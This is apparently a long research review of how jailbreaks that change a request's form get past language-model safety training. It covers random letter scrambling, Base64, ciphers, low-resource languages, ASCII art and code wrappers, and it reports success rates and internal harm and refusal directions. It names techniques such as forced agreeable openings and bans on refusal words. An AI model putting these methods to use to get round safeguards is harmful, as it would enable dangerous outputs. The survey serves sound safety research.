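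Zheng and colleagues' work complicates the argument from scale. They found that models with only pretraining could recognise oddly split words but replied in garbled English, such as "I aam glade tio hear". These models seemed to treat the split words as misspellings and copy the style. When an instruction-tuned Llama had to pick the misspelled word from a pair, where the other word was correct but split into unusual tokens, it did little better than chance (56 percent). Yet the instruction-tuned models answered fluently, and most of that improvement came from training on example conversations. So the fluency learned in post-training does carry over to unusual tokens, despite the modest amount of data.

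A fluent reply suits every prompt, so the model can produce one without having judged the prompt correctly. To refuse, it has to represent the request as one that calls for refusal by the time it starts to answer. Small errors in how the model rebuilds each word from its tokens could add up over a sentence and weaken whatever triggers the refusal, while leaving enough meaning for a useful answer. This is a plausible reading of the two studies together, but neither tested it.

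### Many random changes

A single misspelled or oddly capitalised request usually gets the same refusal as the plain one. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) generated up to 10,000 random variants of each of 159 harmful requests by scrambling letters, changing capitals and altering characters. They counted an attack as successful if any variant of the request got a harmful answer.

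Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 percent of the plain requests when asked once. When it was given variants of each request, it answered at least one variant for 41 percent of the requests within 100 attempts and for 78 percent within 10,000. Within 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o reached 89 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 50 percent. The team read every reply that their automatic judge had flagged, because even a rare judging error could produce a false success over 10,000 attempts.

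Success grew in a regular way. If N is the number of attempts, the results for most models roughly followed a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants the team estimated for each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate on text after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

The growth makes sense if a refusal is a probable outcome and not a fixed one. Chat software normally picks each token partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then:

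1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each jailbreak attempt had, for example, an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent after 10 attempts and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent after 100.

By this formula, the chance of failure on any one request shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used Hughes and colleagues' data to explain the mismatch. Each request followed the exponential pattern, but some had a far lower p than others, which slowed the fall in the average failure rate. The following table compares two invented sets of ten requests, both with an average success rate of 1 percent per attempt.

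| Attempts | All ten requests at 1% | One request at 9.1%, nine at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 67% |

A single-attempt success rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent user could achieve. In real models, success rates vary between requests in the same way. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried 100 random variants of each of 100 requests on three undefended open models. On Gemma-2-9B, 4.3 percent of attempts succeeded. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, about 99 percent would have succeeded within 100 attempts, but only 62 percent did. On Llama-3.1-8B, 11 percent of attempts and 89 percent of requests succeeded, and on Qwen2.5-7B, 17 percent of attempts and 92 percent of requests did.

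The spread can also change which attack looks stronger. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on GPT-4.1-mini, random changes did worse than a rival method on a single attempt but overtook it within 15 attempts. By estimating how p varies between requests, the researchers could use 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a baseline method.

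Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that success depends partly on chance, both in the words the model chooses for its reply and in which variant of the request it receives. When the team sent successful variants again, they got another harmful answer only 15 percent of the time from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so most successful variants had been partly lucky. Varying the request still helped. Over 500 attempts, random variants succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the plain text sent repeatedly. They also worked, though somewhat less often, when the team removed almost all randomness from the model's choice of words. The team found no meaningful link between the changes that worked and the content of the request, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the changes gave the model a reason to help.

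*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) examined how variants of the same request affected the internal activations of five open models, mostly by adding random noise to the embeddings instead of changing letters. The activations on the last token of the prompt predicted much of the difference in jailbreak success between variants of a request, so some variants had already weakened the refusal before the model began its reply.

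Biroli also disputes the power law. In runs of 10,000 variants on two Qwen models, the exponent kept rising with the number of attempts, so a power law fitted to the first 100 forecast poorly. A formula that gave each request its own resistance forecast much better. The absolute success rates are less certain, because they depended heavily on the judge. One judge flagged 4.4 percent of the replies as harmful, while another flagged 0.3 percent of the same replies. In a human check of replies from one of the models, 14 percent of the first judge's flags were correct, compared with 79 percent of the second's.

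Training can make models much less sensitive to random changes. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut the success rate after 7,200 variants from 98 to 14 percent on Llama 2 7B and from 82 to 12 percent on Gemma 2 2B. These are small, old models, and about one request in eight is still a lot, but the improvement shows that reading text as tokens doesn't make this weakness unavoidable.

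A single disguise rarely gets a harmful request past recent large models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) applied six fixed rewrites, including Base64, ciphers and role-play, to 7,826 harmful requests. The rewritten requests succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Claude Fable 5. Each rewrite was tried once per request, and none used random capitals or homoglyphs, so it remains unclear how quickly the success rate would rise on these models over thousands of random variants.

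## Encodings, ciphers and unusual formats

Unlike misspellings or scrambled capitals, which leave most of a request readable, an encoding or cipher can replace every character. Wei and colleagues tested such rewrites in 2023 on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and later work on encoded requests mostly builds on their explanation.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks. The first is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can read inputs that its safety training never covered. The second is competing objectives. A chat model learns to predict likely text and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these objectives conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction or writing something improbable.

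The researchers tested competing objectives by telling the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. Models usually follow harmless instructions about wording, and a refusal is unlikely to follow an agreeable opening. On 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22 percent with this instruction and 6 percent when told to begin with "Hello!" instead. In another test, the prompt banned the words that refusals usually contain. GPT-4 answered 25 percent of the requests under those rules and none when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies.

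These two causes do not match the division between form and persuasion. An instruction about the first words of a reply gives the reader no reason to help. A pub-quiz helper told to start with "Certainly!" could do so and still decline to help until after the quiz. The instruction therefore changes the form of the request, but it works through competing objectives. Persuasion can also succeed because of a gap in safety training. The study's most effective role-play prompt got harmful answers from GPT-4 75 percent of the time but never from Claude v1.3, which seems to have been trained against harmful role-play.

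### Base64 and other simple encodings

The table gives results for several of the encodings that Wei and colleagues tried on the same 32 requests. They labelled each reply by hand as harmful, a refusal, or "unclear", which meant the model had not understood the request.

| Rewrite | "Many hands" becomes | GPT-4: harmful | GPT-4: unclear | Claude v1.3: harmful | Claude v1.3: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
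| None | Many hands | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Leetspeak (symbols for letters) | M@ny h@nds | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Vowels removed | Mny hnds | 16% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| ROT13 (each letter moves 13 places) | Znal unaqf | 16% | 62% | 3% | 91% |
| Base64 alone | TWFueSBoYW5kcw== | 16% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Base64, with an instruction to reply in Base64 | TWFueSBoYW5kcw== | 34% | 0% | 38% | 6% |

The Base64 jailbreak in the last row encodes both the request and the reply, so the team also tested each half separately. When they encoded only the request, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 9 percent of requests and Claude to none. When they left the request in English and asked for a Base64 reply, the rates were 6 and 3 percent. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request matters more, but with 32 requests, the difference on GPT-4 is a single request, and Claude showed the opposite pattern. The evidence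 is stronger that encoding both works far better than encoding either alone.

An encoded reply may help because the words a model has already written affect whether it goes on to refuse. Wei and colleagues noted that the agreeable opening exploits the same property. Base64, their standard example of mismatched generalisation, therefore seems to work partly because of how the reply begins. Combining the causes also makes an attack more successful. When the team combined Base64 with an agreeable opening and a ban on common refusal words, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 56 percent of the requests. Further rules about style and format raised that to 94 percent.

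GPT-3.5 Turbo was much less vulnerable than GPT-4 to Base64 jailbreaks because it could not read Base64. With the full Base64 jailbreak, 91 percent of its replies were unclear and 3 percent were harmful. It was more vulnerable than GPT-4 to role-play in plain English, so its resistance to Base64 did not come from better safety training.

A success rate on encoded requests therefore mixes two quantities. If a "clear" reply is either a refusal or a harmful answer on the right topic, then:

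share of harmful answers = share of clear replies × share of clear replies that are harmful

Removing the vowels and encoding the text in ROT13 each had a 16 percent success rate against GPT-4. With the vowels removed, GPT-4 gave 31 clear replies out of 32 (97 percent), and 5 of those 31 were harmful (16 percent). With ROT13, it gave only 12 clear replies out of 32 (38 percent), and 5 of those 12 were harmful (42 percent). GPT-4 seldom understood ROT13, but when it did, it refused much less often than it did with missing vowels. Twelve replies is a small sample, and a clear reply is an imperfect sign of understanding, because a model can refuse a strange-looking text without understanding it.

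The plain Base64 jailbreak soon became much less effective on GPT-4. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tried it on the June 2023 version, and it succeeded on only one of 520 requests. They used a different set of requests from Wei and colleagues, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 34 percent to 0.2 percent. Yong and colleagues suggested that OpenAI might have added protection against it.

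### Well-known ciphers

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested older and more familiar codes on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One was the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so that "Many hands" becomes "Pdqb kdqgv". Another replaced each character with its number in ASCII, a standard computer code, so that "Many" becomes 77 97 110 121. Their prompt told the model it was an expert in the cipher, explained how the cipher worked, and gave three encoded examples of an assistant answering harmful requests.

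The team also ran two controls. One replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones. The other used plain language throughout but still told the model the conversation was in a code. The table shows what share of 50 sampled replies made sense and what share of replies to 199 requests about crime were unsafe.

| Cipher | Made sense, GPT-3.5 | Made sense, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-4, harmful examples | Unsafe, GPT-4, harmless examples |
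|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | 55% | 40% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | 94% | 73% | 26% |
| ASCII numbers | 48% | 100% | 68% | 2% |
| No cipher, but the prompt mentions one | 100% | 96% | 71% | 1% |

GPT-3.5 could not use Morse code or the Caesar cipher at all, so GPT-4 was again more exposed because it was more capable. The wording of the prompt also contributed. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 71 percent of requests in plain language when the prompt described them as code and included the harmful examples. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the words "Cipher Code" in that prompt with "English", the rate fell to 1 percent. They speculated that language models have a "secret cipher" of their own. A simpler explanation is that the prompt implied the usual behaviour did not apply, by claiming a special code and giving examples of an assistant that never refuses.

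The last column, where the prompts contained no harmful examples to copy, gives a better estimate of the cipher's own effect. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 40 percent of the requests in Morse code, 26 percent in the Caesar cipher and 2 percent in ASCII numbers, which it could read well, compared with 1 percent in plain language. So Morse code and the Caesar cipher weakened refusal on their own, but the examples accounted for much of the headline figures for all three ciphers.

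### Codes invented for the occasion

Yuan and colleagues also invented ciphers by shuffling the alphabet at random, so that no model could have seen them in pretraining. GPT-4 could not use these ciphers, even with more than ten examples, but within about a year newer models could use ciphers of this kind. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models a random bijection, a one-to-one mapping from each letter to its replacement. They explained the code in the prompt, gave a series of worked translations, and then asked the harmful question in that code.

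Researchers can make an invented code as hard or easy as they like. Huang and colleagues controlled the difficulty mainly through "dispersion", the number of letters that the code changes. Swapping only a and e gives a dispersion of 2 and turns "Many hands make light work" into "Meny hends meka light work". A dispersion of 26 changes every letter. The researchers could also replace letters with numbers of two or more digits, which was harder for models.

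Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86 percent of the 320 requests in the HarmBench test set when each was tried in up to 20 random codes, and GPT-4o did so for 59 percent with up to 40. As with random capitals, a request counts as a success if any attempt worked. The figures are otherwise fairly conservative, because people checked each reply that the automatic judge flagged and kept only those that were specific, correct and seriously harmful.

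The two smaller models in the study, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, understood and refused requests with few letters changed, but produced repetitive nonsense or repeated the question when nearly all the letters were changed. The jailbreak worked best between these extremes. As the code gets harder, the share of replies that are clear falls, but the share of clear replies that are harmful rises. The success rate is the product of these two shares, and it peaked at harder codes for stronger models. Google's Gemini models were an exception, as the jailbreak's success rate against them kept rising as the codes got easier.

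Huang and colleagues explain this differently from Wei and colleagues. They argue that a model has limited computation for each reply, and that translating into and out of the code uses up much of it, leaving less for judging whether the request is harmful. They call this computational overload. As evidence, they found that models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell steadily as the codes got harder. This shows that the codes hurt the models' performance, but not that they impair the judgement of harm more than the ability to answer, as a successful jailbreak requires.

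A further experiment casts some doubt on the overload account. The team prompted models to act as guard classifiers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which without a guard gave harmful answers to 74 percent of the requests within six attempts. A guard based on Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly all of these but also blocked 96 percent of harmless requests, presumably because it could not read the code. A guard based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself blocked no harmless requests but lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 percentage points. This guard missed most of the harm even though its only task was to judge the conversation. It still had to decode the text, so overload could explain some of its misses, but a lack of training on such text seems at least as likely.

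### Languages with little training data

People who speak a language can read a request translated into it without decoding anything, so for them the translation changes only the request's form. Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back. They labelled the replies by hand in the same way as Wei and colleagues. The last column of the table gives harmful answers as a share of the clear replies.

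| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear | Harmful share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |

Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Guarani and Hmong have little digital text for a model to learn from. Yong and colleagues reported that 79 percent of harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded when an attacker could try all four languages. The rates for single languages were lower. In Hmong, the rate was only 29 percent because GPT-4 misunderstood most of the requests, and it refused just 5 percent of them.

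In some of these misunderstandings, GPT-4 took a request for a computer script to mean a script for a play, or it named the language and translated the request instead of answering. Some of these errors may have come from Google Translate rather than GPT-4, and the team did not test human translations. The harmful answers were also less detailed than those GPT-4 gave to role-play prompts in English.

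Yong and colleagues saw the results as mismatched generalisation, since most safety training was in English. A service could block Morse code without inconveniencing many people, but it could hardly block a language such as Zulu, because about 1.2 billion people speak languages with little training data and write in them for ordinary reasons.

### Words drawn in ASCII art

Most of the rewrites so far are harder for people to read than for capable models. ASCII art, which draws shapes with ordinary keyboard characters, is the reverse. Most people can read this at once:

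```
#   #   ###
#   #    #
#####    #
#   #    #
#   #   ###
```

The model receives a sequence of tokens for hash signs, spaces and line breaks, and has to work out from their positions that they spell "HI". *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models do this. GPT-4 identified 25 percent of single letters and digits, and Llama 2 7B identified 1 percent. With strings of two to four characters, GPT-4 got 3 percent right, and the other models got less than 1 percent.

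The team then took 50 harmful requests and drew only the word most likely to trigger a refusal, leaving the rest in plain text. When the team could choose the typeface, GPT-4 gave an extremely harmful answer to 32 percent of the requests, Claude 2 to 52 percent and GPT-3.5 to 78 percent. None of the models could read the drawn letters reliably. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models guessed the missing word from the rest of the sentence, as a reader can in "How do I bake a loaf of ___?" If so, the models understood enough of the request to answer it, but the word that would normally have made them refuse never appeared in a form they recognised.

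The attack probably relied partly on the models reading some of the letters, because stacking the letters vertically cut the average success rate over five models from 52 to 31 percent. But training GPT-3.5 to recognise the drawn characters, which raised its accuracy on them from 10 to 72 percent, only reduced the share of extremely harmful answers from 72 to 64 percent, a difference of four requests. That training taught the model to name letters and contained no refusals, so it improved the model's reading without extending its safety training to what it read.

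### Requests set as code or documents

Computer code is common in pretraining text but looks little like the conversations in most safety training examples. *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) placed 520 harmful requests inside unfinished programs and asked eight models to complete the programs. The attack worked more often when the request looked less like prose. The average success rate was 51 percent when the request was stored as a whole sentence, 68 percent when it was split into separate words in order, and 78 percent when those words were in reverse order.

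Individual models varied widely around this average. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 the rate rose from 12 to 32 to 81 percent, and for Claude 2 from 24 to 36 to 84. GPT-3.5 already answered 94 percent of the requests when they were whole sentences, so there was little room for an increase. For Llama 2 7B the rate rose from 33 to 88 percent and then fell to 54, the same pattern that Huang and colleagues found with invented codes. When the words were in reverse order, the smaller models tended to treat the first word of the request as the whole task.

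Ren and colleagues also varied the programming language, using whole-sentence requests. Attacks on Claude 2 succeeded 24 percent of the time in Python and 74 percent in Go, a less common language. They attribute this to the smaller amount of Go code in training. But the rate in C++, which is very common, was 72 percent, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Rarity fits the GPT-4 results better, which were 12 percent in Python, 16 in C++ and 40 in Go.

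Researchers suspected that training on code had left the models with a strong tendency to finish any program they were given. To test this, they put an ordinary sorting program before the request. On a set of 50 requests, the attack's success rate rose from 32 to 42 percent on GPT-4 and from 36 to 54 percent on Claude 2. Adding the sorting program to plain-text requests had no effect. The sorting program made the prompt more like ordinary code, so refusal seems to weaken when text is common in pretraining but rare in safety training, not whenever text is strange. But a strong habit of completing code is also a competing objective, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

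Asking for a reply in a fixed format can have a similar effect. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 38 percent of requests for an encyclopedia article on the forbidden topic, and to 34 percent of requests for a reply in JSON, a format for structured data. For Claude v1.3, the rates were 0 and 9 percent.

All these success rates come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and they are a poor guide to how current models handle the same kinds of prompt.

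### What changes as models improve

More capable models can read more forms of text. In 2023, Wei and colleagues expected this to make more jailbreaks possible. For example, they wrote that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13 but that GPT-5 might. Comparisons between weaker and stronger models mostly support their prediction. A model must decode a request before it can usefully answer it, so a model that can read an encoding is at risk until it also learns to refuse harmful requests written in it.

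Greater ability may reduce the risk again. A model that reasons before it answers can write out the decoded request and judge the plain version. Even without special training, models in Yuan and colleagues' early trials tended to translate a cipher into English when given no other instructions, so the team added an instruction to prevent this. Decoding the request may not be enough, since OpenAI's first reasoning models often answered past-tense requests after noting that the requests might be harmful.

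Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how well recent models work through a disguise. They are researchers at Anthropic, and they applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to five Claude models. Many of the jailbreaks came from people whom Anthropic rewards for finding weaknesses. One hides the text in a series of chess moves, and another in offsets from Fibonacci numbers. The researchers applied them to harmless multiple-choice questions in science, mostly biology, and compared the models' accuracy with and without each jailbreak:

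relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. It averaged 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, whose accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points in absolute terms. For Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort, it averaged 7.7 percent, or 7.1 percentage points. The team tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, so these figures estimate how much accuracy a skilled attacker would still lose.

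Decoding ability explains much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues checked replies from three of the models on one set of hard science questions, and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that did not use ciphers also reduced Haiku's accuracy considerably, but they had very little effect on the accuracy of Sonnet 4 and more capable models.

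Models still perform worse on harder work when it is encoded. Across all the models, accuracy fell by an average of 22 percent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12 percent on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a longer, step-by-step task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by 40 percent. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it.

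Because the questions were harmless, the study shows whether models can work in these forms, not whether they would refuse harmful requests in them. The team partly addressed this gap with a smaller test, applying the jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests and checking whether Anthropic's guard classifier would block the exchange. The classifier blocked most of the jailbreaks almost every time. The Fibonacci cipher got past it for 52 to 92 percent of the requests, depending on the model, but reduced the model's performance by roughly a third. The only jailbreak that often evaded the classifier with little loss of performance left the question in plain text and added a string found by automated search.

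Current models can also recognise harmful intent in disguised text when asked to look for it. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four large Chinese models on web-attack payloads, the text an attacker sends to a website to make it leak data or run commands. Attackers often disguise payloads with nested encodings or broken-up syntax to get past filters. The study compared 100 plain payloads with 100 disguised versions and scored each model's explanation of the attack's purpose out of 5.

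| Model | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 4.65 | 4.55 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.78 | 4.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.68 | 4.68 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.77 | 4.81 |

Scores for GLM and Kimi fell by small but statistically significant amounts, while the changes for DeepSeek and Qwen were not significant. The models could often explain an attack's purpose, but they were much worse at working out how it was disguised, and fully identified the technique in only 49 to 59 percent of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was also one of the models tested, graded the answers and scored leniently, so the scores are more useful for comparing plain with disguised text than as absolute marks.

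The models in that study had instructions to analyse attacks, which is easier than noticing harm while trying to be helpful. Franco's 2026 test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 almost never complied with requests in Base64, ciphers and other fixed disguises, is closer to ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues had found that the slightly older Opus 4.6 could work through most such disguises with little loss. Together, the results suggest that Anthropic's recent models refuse most encoded requests because they can read them, rather than because they fail to decode them. The studies used different models and prompts, and neither shows how much of the improvement comes from reasoning over the decoded text and how much from safety training on a wider range of forms.

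## Recognising harm and refusing as separate steps inside the model

To refuse a disguised request, a model has to work out what it asks for, judge that it is harmful, and produce a refusal. Any of these steps can fail. Suppose a pub-quiz helper who has been told not to give out answers gets a note in Morse code asking for the final answer. The helper may be unable to decode the note, may decode it without noticing that it asks for a quiz answer, or may notice and give the answer anyway.

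The same layers of a language model recover the request, recognise harm and refuse, so these three steps help locate a failure but don't correspond to separate parts of the model. A failure to recover the request is usually clear from the reply alone. But a harmful answer looks the same whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. Researchers have tried to tell these two failures apart by measuring activations, mostly in open models.

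### A direction that drives refusal

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing averages. They ran each of their models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, and for each template token after the user's text, they calculated:

r = μ − ν

Here μ is the mean activation on the harmful instructions and ν is the mean on the harmless ones. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If the harmful instructions averaged (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), r would be (4, 0), because only the first number differs between the two groups' averages.

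This calculation gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position. The team tested the candidates and chose the one that best triggered refusals when added to the activations and best prevented refusals when removed, while changing little else.

The team added the chosen direction to every token at one layer in a single step, x ← x + r. When they did this to Gemma 7B and asked for three physical benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused.

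These interventions show that the direction helps cause refusals, but not what it represents. The models refused nearly all plain harmful requests and answered nearly all harmless ones, so comparing the two groups can't show whether the direction represents that a request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse.

### A separate direction for harm

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's text are missing, which suggested that the refusal forms on those tokens. They therefore compared activations on the last token of the user's instruction with activations on the last token of the template, just before the reply.

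At each position, they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which cluster the mismatched requests were closer to.

| Request | On the last token of the instruction | On the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to the harmful cluster | Closer to the answered cluster |
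| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to the harmless cluster | Closer to the refused cluster |

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped requests by harmfulness. At the end of the template, they grouped them by how the model was about to reply. The team then calculated a harmfulness direction in the same way as the refusal direction, but on the last token of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues reported in a conference talk that the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2. A value of 1 would mean that the directions are the same, and 0 that they are perpendicular.

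Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed a test in which the two would have different effects. In their reply-inversion experiment, they showed the model a user's request and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so the correct answer sounded like agreement when the request was harmful and like refusal when it was harmless.

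| What the user wants | Normal answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make something dangerous | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Changing the harmfulness direction altered the model's answer about whether a request was harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally made the model answer "No" in both cases, even when "No" meant that a dangerous request was harmless.

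The experiment also raises doubts about what the refusal direction does. A reader pointed out in an online discussion that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction might work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. They also said that if the prompt didn't specify the two possible answers, a model with the direction added would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "no".

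For jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was weak overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some methods. The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the cluster for harmful requests or the one for harmless requests. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent for the guard classifier Llama Guard 3. In most of these cases, then, Qwen2 seems to have represented the request as harmful but still answered it.

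The 75 percent figure covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure false alarms. But Zhao and colleagues found Latent Guard particularly good at recognising harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused, so the detector probably doesn't flag everything. The harmfulness signal also changed little when they retrained models to accept harmful instructions.

### Jailbreaks that suppress different signals

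*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) compared three jailbreaks by measuring how strongly successful prompts activated each of the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B. The measurements came from a late layer where the directions were nearly perpendicular.

DAN, which gives the model a persona, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed the harm signal, but the refusal signal stayed active. CodeAttack, which hides the request in an unfinished program, suppressed both, and its prompts looked much like harmless ones. The team found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B.

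The DAN result is consistent with the model recognising the harm but failing to refuse. CodeAttack is harder to classify. The program splits the request into pieces, and the model may not put them together until it starts completing the code. In that case, the model may not have recognised the harm by the end of the prompt because it hasn't yet fully recovered the request.

PAIR doesn't fit the simple account that the refusal direction drives refusal, because the refusal signal was active and the model still didn't decline. The signal may have been too weak, or refusal may also need the harm signal, but the measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

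Chua and colleagues also measured the signals over the first 32 tokens of the replies. Both returned strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. The team concluded that the models recognise harmful content as they write it, when it is too late to refuse. However, one would expect the reply-side harm direction to respond to harmful text, because the team built it by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones.

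### Training that links harm to refusal

If some jailbreaks work by separating a model's recognition of harm from its refusal, then training the model to activate both signals together should block attacks that leave one of them intact. This training should help much less against CodeAttack, which leaves little of either signal.

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method that does this. It measures p_harm, the cosine similarity between the activation on the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref, the equivalent for refusal on the template token. For a harmful prompt, training tries to reduce this quantity:

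max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

The constant m is the level that both signals should reach. In an invented example where m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. For a harmless prompt, the quantity is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both signals down to zero or below.

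The method applies the same rule to the start of the reply. It also trains the model on written refusals and keeps the model's replies to harmless prompts close to the original ones. The directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them every 200 training steps.

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with ordinary training on the same harmful prompts and refusals. They tested both against PAIR, CodeAttack, the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues, and DeepInception, which places a request inside nested fiction. The last row of the table gives the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

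| | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Ordinary training | HARC | Qwen-2.5-7B: original | Ordinary training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47% | 5% | 6% | 75% | 16% | 14% |
| Persuasion | 66% | 4% | 1% | 73% | 28% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 25% | 9% | 1% | 64% | 9% | 1% |
| CodeAttack | 35% | 46% | 29% | 42% | 51% | 34% |
| Harmless requests refused | 11% | 24% | 4% | 9% | 34% | 3% |

CodeAttack's success rate fell far less than the others' did, as the account predicts. After training, its prompts still looked like harmless ones inside both models. Chua and colleagues explain that the method can only amplify an existing signal, and CodeAttack prompts barely activate either direction.

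The other rows are weaker evidence for the account. Ordinary refusal training worked about as well as HARC against PAIR, so blocking that attack doesn't require linking the two directions. HARC's low refusal rate on harmless requests may be partly due to its component that preserves harmless replies, which the ordinary training lacked.

On Llama-3.1-70B, CodeAttack succeeded 69 percent of the time before HARC and 24 percent afterwards, a much bigger drop than on the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model may extract more of the request from the code before it replies, which would give the training a harm signal to use. The team didn't test that explanation, nor did they test attacks designed to defeat HARC.

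### Harm signals in encoded text

Ciphers allow a cleaner test of whether a model's judgement of harm depends on recovering the request, because researchers can measure the harm signal before and after teaching the model to read a cipher. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*.

They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, to detect harmful exchanges about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. The probe scored each token, averaged the scores over windows of 16 tokens, and then averaged the eight highest window averages. This made one alarming word in an innocent chemistry question less likely to trigger it.

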